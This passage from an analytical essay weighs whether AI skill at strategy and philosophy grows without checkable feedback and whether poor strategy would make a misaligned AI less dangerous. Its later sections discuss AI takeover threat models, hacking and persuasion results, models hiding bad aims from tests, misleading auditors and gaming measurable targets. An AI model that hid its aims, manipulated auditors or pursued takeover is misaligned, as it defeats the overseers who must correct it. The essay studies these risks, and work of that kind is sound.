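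(0.70 / 0.30) / (0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 1.9 to 1

or in about 66% of comparisons. If a flattering model told a general that his interceptors worked, a test on the firing range would soon contradict it, but nothing comparable happens when it tells him that his country's resolve will deter the rival.

Raters can also reject good reasoning because it is unfamiliar. Many European raters in 1700 would have marked down an argument that slavery was wrong. The research group Forethought has discussed on its podcast how selecting against moral reasoning that seems weird to people could lock in something mediocre.

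### Why philosophers converge so little

Philosophy is a hard test of whether skill can grow without results to check answers against, because able people have worked on it for more than two thousand years and experiments could answer hardly any of its big questions. Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, accepts that philosophy has progressed but argues that philosophers have converged on true answers to their big questions far less than scientists and mathematicians have on theirs.

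He compares the 23 problems that the mathematician David Hilbert set out in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven, while none of Russell's has an answer that everyone accepts. The comparison is a little unfair, since Hilbert was choosing problems for specialists and Russell was writing an introduction for beginners, but only a very different list would close the gap.

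Chalmers traces much of the gap to how easily philosophers can reject one another's premises. Suppose someone argues that all lives count equally, so the country should count foreign deaths in full and therefore buy the air defences. An official who is certain that a government owes more to its own citizens will reject the first step, and loses little by doing so. A mathematician who rejected an axiom or a physicist who rejected a well-repeated measurement would lose a great deal. Philosophical arguments therefore tend to produce more sophisticated versions of each view and seldom eliminate one.

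Chalmers points out that distance from observation can't fully explain why philosophers don't converge, because mathematics is just as far from experiment. Mathematicians converge because they share starting points and agree on what counts as a valid step. Another popular explanation is that questions leave philosophy once somebody finds a reliable way to answer them, as those of physics and psychology did. Chalmers thinks this is partly right but doesn't explain why the remaining questions are so resistant. He also considers whether some of them, perhaps including those of ethics, have no objective answers.

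Chalmers leaves open whether greater intelligence would help. Some philosophers believe the big questions are too hard for people. He replies that people are only just clever enough for a great deal of science and mathematics, so philosophy might also be within reach. He thinks that someone who knew all the fundamental facts about nature, and reasoned perfectly, could work out every other truth, including the philosophical ones. On that view, weak feedback holds philosophers back because they reason imperfectly, and a much better reasoner would need less feedback.

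### What philosophers disagree about

An earlier survey, in 2009, asked professional philosophers 30 questions. Only one answer, that the external world exists and people can know about it, had more than 80% support. On 23 of the questions the most popular answer had less than 60%.

The 2020 survey had 1,785 respondents and 100 questions, though not everyone answered every question. For each question, the table gives the share of those who answered that accepted or leaned towards each view. The rest gave other answers.

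| Question | Most popular answer | Main rival |
|---|---|---|
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No: 75% | Yes: 18% |
| Can two people with the same evidence rationally disagree? | Yes: 70% | No: 19% |
| Should someone turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one? | Yes: 63% | No: 13% |
| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes: 62% | No: 26% |
| Newcomb's problem: take one box or two? | Two: 39% | One: 31% |

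Newcomb's problem bears most directly on strategy. A predictor that is almost never wrong has prepared an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. People who take only the closed box nearly always leave richer than those who take both. Those who favour taking both reply that the money is already in place, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed box.

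Everyone in this dispute wants more money, so different aims don't explain it. Running the experiment a thousand times wouldn't settle it either, because both sides already expect the people who take one box to end up richer. They disagree about whether ending up richer is the right test of a good choice. Governments face a similar question when a rival can predict what they will do. A country that has threatened to retaliate may gain nothing by retaliating after an attack, but a reputation for being willing to retaliate might have prevented the attack.

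The philosophers agreed more about capital punishment than about Newcomb's problem, which is awkward for anyone who expects skill to converge and values to scatter. But more than half of them worked in the United States and most belonged to the same philosophical tradition, so their moral agreement may partly reflect a shared culture. Fewer than a quarter of the people invited completed the survey. On the general theory behind moral verdicts they were badly divided, with between 31% and 37% supporting each of the three main accounts of right action. (They could support more than one.)

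Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of people who took both surveys. Among them, support for most views changed by less than two percentage points over eleven years. These are net changes, so some people may have switched sides in opposite directions, but the result fits the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds.

If the 70% are right that rational people can disagree on the same evidence, two AI advisers could recommend opposite policies without either lacking skill. Anyone comparing them would have to treat some of their disagreement as neither error nor drift.

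### Teaching an AI system to do philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, compares AI doing philosophy to AI drawing hands. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he notes that image generators of the time drew landscapes well but gave people six fingers or two thumbs. Hands were rare, small and often half hidden in the training pictures. Good philosophy is also rare in training text, and a lot of poor work is labelled philosophy too. But anyone can easily spot a bad hand, developers can photograph more hands, and anatomy explains how hands should look. None of these remedies exists for philosophy. Dai later added that image generators had become much better at hands, as one would expect from his argument.

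Dai worries that technology will advance faster than the wisdom needed to handle it. A commenter on the essay asked why philosophy deserved special concern, since training on human ratings rewards anything that looks good, including bad economic policies. Dai replied that countries can probably recover from bad economic policies. This is a reason to treat philosophy as more urgent, but Dai's answer also concedes that the training problem extends well beyond philosophy.

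In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, gives a more practical reason to care. He says philosophers take an idea such as honesty or knowledge and work out how it applies to unfamiliar cases. An AI system has to do the same whenever it faces a situation its training didn't cover. He gives the example of manipulation. People agree that brainwashing is manipulative, but they are much less sure about emotional rhetoric, and a system that could predict people's reactions far better than any advertiser would face hard cases constantly.

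Such a system couldn't always ask people. The case might be too complicated to explain, or there might be no time. The answer might also depend on how the system phrased the question, with people approving under one phrasing and objecting under another. Human approval would then no longer be an independent check, because the system being judged could choose the answer by choosing the phrasing.

Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to do philosophy in the way people would endorse on reflection from the disposition to do it. He expects advanced systems to acquire the ability eventually, because a system can learn how people would extend their ideas. He worries more about whether they will use it. This keeps capability and values apart, but only by replacing the question of what is right with the question of what people would accept. He admits that different people might accept different things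 even after long reflection, in which case someone has to decide whose reflection counts.

He also argues that the problem is limited, because many philosophical mistakes do little lasting harm and nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI system shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives.

In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai describes how training for good values might damage skill. He argues that nobody has established what values ultimately are, so a competent reasoner should be unsure. A system that took seriously the possibility that objective moral truths exist and sometimes conflict with what people want couldn't be certain that it ought to do what people want. If developers train that doubt away, the system may adopt whichever theory of ethics makes obedience look safest, or learn to hide its doubts. Dai thinks it could plausibly adopt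 a strong form of the view that there are no objective moral truths. Only 26% of the philosophers in the survey favoured any form of that view.

Dai is unsure how much weight the argument deserves, and he offers no experiment. A commenter suggested that developers could have one system do philosophy and others follow instructions. That might protect the reasoning, but readers would still have to judge the philosophy.

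### Good judgement as a general skill

Defenders of the weak version of the asymmetry claim can argue that good judgement is one more skill that a general reasoner acquires. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that natural selection never rewarded correct philosophy, yet people have worked out some of it. He thinks general intelligence might make AI systems competent at philosophy too, and gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build systems that find the right answers to important moral questions.

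If he is right, skill carries over even to questions whose answers are never tested by results, as the weak version requires. But this would also threaten the other half of the claim, because systems that could all reason their way to the right moral answers would no longer differ in their moral beliefs. A defender would have to argue that they could still differ in motivation, since a system can know what is right without caring about it.

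The evidence for this view relies on people already having philosophical knowledge, which is hard to show where experts disagree. One of the author's examples is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers wake someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and ask her on each waking how likely it is that the coin landed heads. He claims to know the answer is one third. In the 2020 survey, 28% agreed with him, 19% said one half, and more than half gave some other response. He also concedes that careful reflection may only make a system's beliefs consistent, which doesn't help if it started from the wrong ones.

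He describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman to address this. Developers would build several systems that reason in different ways, some relying more on intuition and others on simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with known answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, then trust the best one on questions whose answers nobody can check. The plan could weed out bad habits of reasoning, but it couldn't choose between two systems that reason identically and differ only on whether foreign deaths count in full, because both would give the same answers on the tests.

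### Good judgement as partly a matter of values

A second view is that some of what looks like strategic or philosophical skill is an expression of values, and so is as arbitrary as they are. One commenter on Dai's essay about hands calls philosophy, and to some extent even the theory of rational choice, an aspect of what a system values. Carlsmith partly agrees. He suspects that the way people extend moral ideas to new cases is peculiar to humans, so teaching it may be closer to raising someone in a culture than to teaching physics.

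On this view, the asymmetry claim holds for fewer abilities. It would still apply to predicting what air defences do, but much of what people call wise advice would count as values rather than capability, and the claim predicts that values drift. A country that trained an excellent forecaster would therefore have no reason to expect it to give wise advice too.

An unresolved question is not necessarily a matter of values. Nobody knows *r* in the air-defence decision, but its true value doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction. He thinks different alien species might well converge on how to judge whether a new technology is safe, because there is a real answer, even if it comes late. There may be no such answer about how to treat pigs in medical experiments.

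### Checkable and uncheckable questions

Critics of the asymmetry claim can say that whether people can check an answer matters more than whether the question is about capability or values. On this view, capability seems to converge because most of the skills people have measured are checkable, and values seem to drift because most moral questions aren't. Strategy would then drift as values do, because strategic questions are also hard to check.

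This account fits the results on software and research, but it needs a careful definition of a check. If argument counts as a check, as it does in mathematics, then philosophy has some checks too, since philosophers have refuted particular theories with counterexamples. If argument doesn't count, the account wrongly predicts that mathematicians should have scattered.

"Uncheckable" questions include those whose answers arrive late and those whose answers can never be verified. For forecasts and claims about safety, the feedback is only delayed, so, as Carlsmith suggests, developers can have a system practise on similar questions that resolve sooner or have already been resolved. The system might then improve what Byrnes calls discernment and apply it to slower questions, but ethical questions have no outcomes to practise on.

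What can be checked also depends on whom the system serves. No result could show that $15 million is the right value for a life, but officials can ask an adviser for its figure and see in a minute whether it matches the government's. They can do the same for foreign deaths and the discount rate, if they know to ask and the system answers honestly. They have no comparable way to check *r*, because the government doesn't know it either.

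## Whether poor strategic skill would make a misaligned AI less dangerous

If a government can't check *r*, an AI system that wanted to take power from it couldn't check *r* either. The system would know what it wanted, but it would have to guess how officials, companies and armies would respond, and it could seldom try twice. If weak feedback leaves AI systems poor at strategy, a system with bad values might fail because it plans poorly.

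### Why planning far ahead may gain little from intelligence

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI systems may far surpass people in many technical fields. They distinguish kinds of work by how soon people can judge the result. People can judge a bridge design or software on its own merits, but nobody can judge a ten-year company strategy with confidence until the company has followed it. A system that does the first kind of work has short-term goals, and one that does the second kind has long-term goals.

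A system with long-term goals that tried to take over would face people who already had excellent short-term AI to help them. Barak and Edelman doubt that its advantage over those people would be large, because the world becomes unpredictable beyond some distance. In a chaotic system, small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. Suppose an error doubles every *T* days, and a forecast starts with an error of *e*, measured as a fraction of the largest possible error. The forecast becomes useless after about

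*T* × log₂(1 / *e*)

days. If *T* is 2, a forecaster who makes the starting error 1,000 times smaller gains only 2 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 20 days. After that, a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone who uses past averages. Barak and Edelman expect politics and business to follow a similar pattern, though they don't claim that either is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

Barak and Edelman compare two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other made up entirely of AI systems. An AI adviser can explain how a decision will improve something measurable, such as how selling a product at a loss will gain market share. An AI chief executive would therefore have an advantage only if it followed plans too intricate to explain, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after working through an enormous number of replies. The directors would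 have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such plans work outside games, because chance events and unpredictable people keep disrupting them.

They also doubt that training would produce good long-range planners. If each step of a task has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a system finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) but a 1,000-step task only about 0.004% of the time, which leaves training almost no successes to reward. They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems mostly on short tasks, which would do little to encourage long-term goals. GPT-3, for example, didn't learn to lower its average penalty by writing "blah" over and over to make later words easier to predict, because its training scored one token at a time on text that people had written. This part of the argument has held up less well than the part about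 unpredictability, because developers now train models on tasks that would take a person an hour or more.

### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman use Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests as evidence that leadership depends less on intelligence than engineering or medicine does.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (kronor) |
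|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more staff | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Heads of firms with 25 to 249 staff | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 staff | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |

The heads of the largest firms scored below doctors on cognitive tests but earned three times as much. If quick and accurate thinking were the key to running a company or a country, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

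The table shows who gets each job, which is weak evidence of what makes people good at it. Medical schools choose students largely by academic results, whereas voters and company boards look for other qualities too. Heads of larger firms also scored higher than heads of smaller ones, as one would expect if intelligence helped. The gap between the highest and lowest groups is less than one standard deviation, so the table can't show what a system far more capable than any of these people would achieve.

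### Limits that trained people have nearly reached

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people owe their power mainly to their tools, and that AI is another tool. They think few tasks leave as much room to improve on human performance as chess does. On many others, much of the error comes from unavoidable chance, and trained people already do nearly as well as anyone could.

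On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI systems would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Results so far don't contradict the forecasting prediction, since the best AI systems roughly match superforecasters on ForecastBench. But those systems caught up quickly and may still surpass them.

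Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to catch badly behaved systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it control of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, and point out that researchers can examine a system's internal workings. They think agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period, in open-ended situations, will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous".

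Early tests of this kind work well only if they resemble the later job. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a program that the company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when Epic tested it but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could rely on the doctor's diagnosis. Hospitals could discover the problem because it soon became clear which patients had sepsis. A strategic adviser could pass a similarly misleading test, and its users might not find out for decades.

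### Skill compared with people's skill

An AI system could be a poor strategist by any absolute standard and still beat the people who oppose it, because they lack feedback on strategy too.

Even a small advantage matters if there are many contests. Suppose a system competes with people for 101 contracts and has a 55% chance of winning each one. If the results are independent, it has about an 84% chance of winning most of them. In a single nuclear crisis, though, the same system would have only a 55% chance of doing better than its opponent.

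Barak and Edelman can reply that people would also have AI help. That reply depends on people with AI help staying competitive with AI alone, and chess is a discouraging example. They note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs regularly beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person would add nothing.

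Unpredictability also does less harm to a strategist who can change course. A sailor who can't forecast next week's wind can still reach port by adjusting the sails each hour. Barak and Edelman's argument is weaker against a simple plan to acquire money, computers and influence, which would be useful however events turned out, than against an intricate plan that must go right from the start. A reader commenting on their essay adds that an AI system needs only one kind of long-range plan that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists.

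### Breaking into computers

Hacking can give a system access to money, information and machines, and it provides much faster feedback than politics does. An attack may take many steps, but the attacker often learns within seconds whether a stolen password works. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, one of these networks involves a 32-step attack that would take human experts about 20 hours.

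In results from May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed that attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a system would need a success rate of 0.6^(1/32) ≈ 98.4% on each step to finish 60% of its attempts. Quick feedback makes that reliability easier to reach, because an attacker can notice a failed step and try something else.

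The ranges were small networks with no defenders, and the model started with access to them. Help Net Security's report on AISI's April tests, *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, says the model couldn't reliably attack well-protected networks by itself. AISI's researchers had told it to attack, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, so the results measure skill and not inclination. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's release led to no catastrophe. That is some evidence about how people use such models and how well defenders cope, but little about what a system trying to do harm could achieve.

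These results don't surprise Barak and Edelman, who expected AI to surpass people at hacking. They hope defenders will use the same skills to write provably secure software. Whether an AI could gain power by hacking then depends on how quickly organisations repair their systems, and many small organisations may be slow.

### Persuading people

Barak and Edelman were more doubtful about manipulation. They say anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps.

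A large study has since compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British volunteers to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each volunteer then exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for the policy, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The table shows by how many points each group of human persuaders raised agreement, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how many more points AI raised it than that group did.

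| Human persuaders | Points they added | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

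The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the ordinary version. Inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones, and volunteers were hardly more likely to suspect a partner who made more of them.

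In another experiment, volunteers could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned volunteers again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

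This counts against Barak and Edelman's suggestion that intelligence hardly helps with persuasion, at least in short written conversations with paid strangers. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about getting people to act against their own interests. They had already called a £20 donation in an earlier test a small cost, so £1 is an even weaker test of their prediction. An engineer whom an AI system asks to disable a safety control has much more to lose.

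The study also shows that researchers can get quick feedback on one kind of social judgement, since they had a score minutes after each conversation. AISI, which helped run the study, doesn't let the researchers share most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use those marked with results to train a more persuasive model. But a model trained on those scores would learn to produce changes of mind that mostly fade within a year.

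### How weak feedback could make a system more dangerous

A poor strategist may misjudge its own chances. Suppose a system would gain four times as much from a successful takeover as it would lose from a failed attempt. It should try only if its chance of success, *p*, satisfies

4 × *p* > 1 − *p*

which means *p* above 20%. If the true chance is 2%, a system that judges its chances well will never try. One that thinks its chance is 30% will try, and will succeed 2% of the time. Here worse judgement raises the risk of takeover from zero to 2%, and the failed attempts could also do great harm. If fifty such systems each tried once, at least one would succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%, assuming that people learned nothing from the earlier failures.

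A misaligned AI's clumsy attempt to seize power would probably give developers clear evidence of its bad aims, which a more patient system would avoid revealing. Overconfidence is therefore most dangerous when the first attempt can do irreversible damage.

A system can also do harm by pursuing what its users can measure at the expense of what they can't. Suppose a hospital judges its AI manager by waiting times. The manager can shorten the queue by shortening appointments, and doctors may then miss early cancers. The hospital will see the shorter queue this month, but the missed cancers will appear over several years and could have been missed for other reasons. A more skilled manager would shorten the queue further, and doctors might miss more cancers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a simpler case, where anyone watching could see the mistake. A program trained to race boats learned to circle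 one area for points instead of finishing the course.

Research on AI safety may suffer from the same imbalance. Suppose AI agents do checkable work ten times as fast as people and uncheckable work twice as fast. A ten-month project to make models more capable, made up entirely of checkable work, would take one month. A ten-month safety project in which half the work is uncheckable would take 5/10 + 5/2 = 3 months. If both projects started together, the more capable model would arrive two months before the safety work was finished.

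Rushing the half of the work that can't be checked could also leave developers with reassuring but wrong results. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were bad at judging whether their data could settle a question, and judging whether a test shows that a model is safe is the same kind of problem. A misaligned system doing safety research would also have a motive to give a misleading answer. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that such systems might use persuasion on their auditors.

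### Random errors or a steady wrong aim

Whether bad plans lead to a takeover or an accident depends partly on how a system fails. A system that makes a different mistake each time is hard to rely on, but it is unlikely to carry out a long scheme. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving the same model the same task many times, usually at least 30. They used the formula that splits error into bias and variance, applying it to repeated attempts by one model instead of single answers from many models. Their measure, which they call error-incoherence, is

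variance / (bias² + variance)

A model that picks the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors are entirely inconsistent scores 1.

The models' errors were more inconsistent on questions that needed longer reasoning and on coding tasks that took more actions. Because harder questions also take longer, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but less consistent in their errors. In one family, larger models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were about as inconsistent or more so, though that trend was noisy.

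In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Pope and Millidge would expect this result if aims were easier to teach than skill. But the training data defined the target exactly, which no training data can do for human values.

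Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that their measure gives only the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose an early model has a bias² of 0.10 and a variance of 0.10, and a later one has 0.001 and 0.009. The later model's score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although its total error is one-twentieth as large. RobertM asks why anyone should expect such a model not to pursue harmful goals. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, answered that it would be a much better position to be in. Sohl-Dickstein also expects measured trends to be a better guide than thought experiments to how superintelligent systems will fail.

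RobertM's other objection, which matters more here, is that the study in effect assumes that no model is deceiving its testers. A model hiding bad aims could answer the test questions correctly, so its aims would add nothing to the measured error. Other critics argue that the experiments don't settle the conclusion (*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*) or that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes (*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*).

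Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had clear targets. They worry that where developers specify the objective badly, the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted will become the main error as other errors shrink. The hospital manager would then shorten appointments consistently, and each new version would do so more skilfully.

Averaging several attempts reduced the inconsistent part of the error in proportion to the number of attempts. A government could use this by asking a model for advice many times before acting. An agent acting on its own often can't do the same, because it can't withdraw an ultimatum and see how the other side would have responded to a different one.

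### Deliberate takeover and accident

Poor strategic skill offers some protection against deliberate takeover. It protects best against plans that require predicting how governments and armies will react over many years, and less well against a system that can get what it needs by breaking into computers or winning many small contests. It may offer none if the first attempt can't be undone and the system is too confident to notice that its plan is bad.

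Accidents can happen without a plan or a bad aim, and weak strategic skill makes them more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and competition to prevent many of them, and contrast self-driving cars with social media. People can usually tell when a car has caused a crash, and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. Researchers still dispute what harm social media's recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. Strategic advice is more like social media, because its users may never learn whether it caused a loss.

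Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because, they say, it involves classified systems and needs separate study. Their reassurance therefore doesn't cover a nuclear crisis, where a system with peaceful goals could start a war by recommending a threat, wrongly predicting that the other side would back down.
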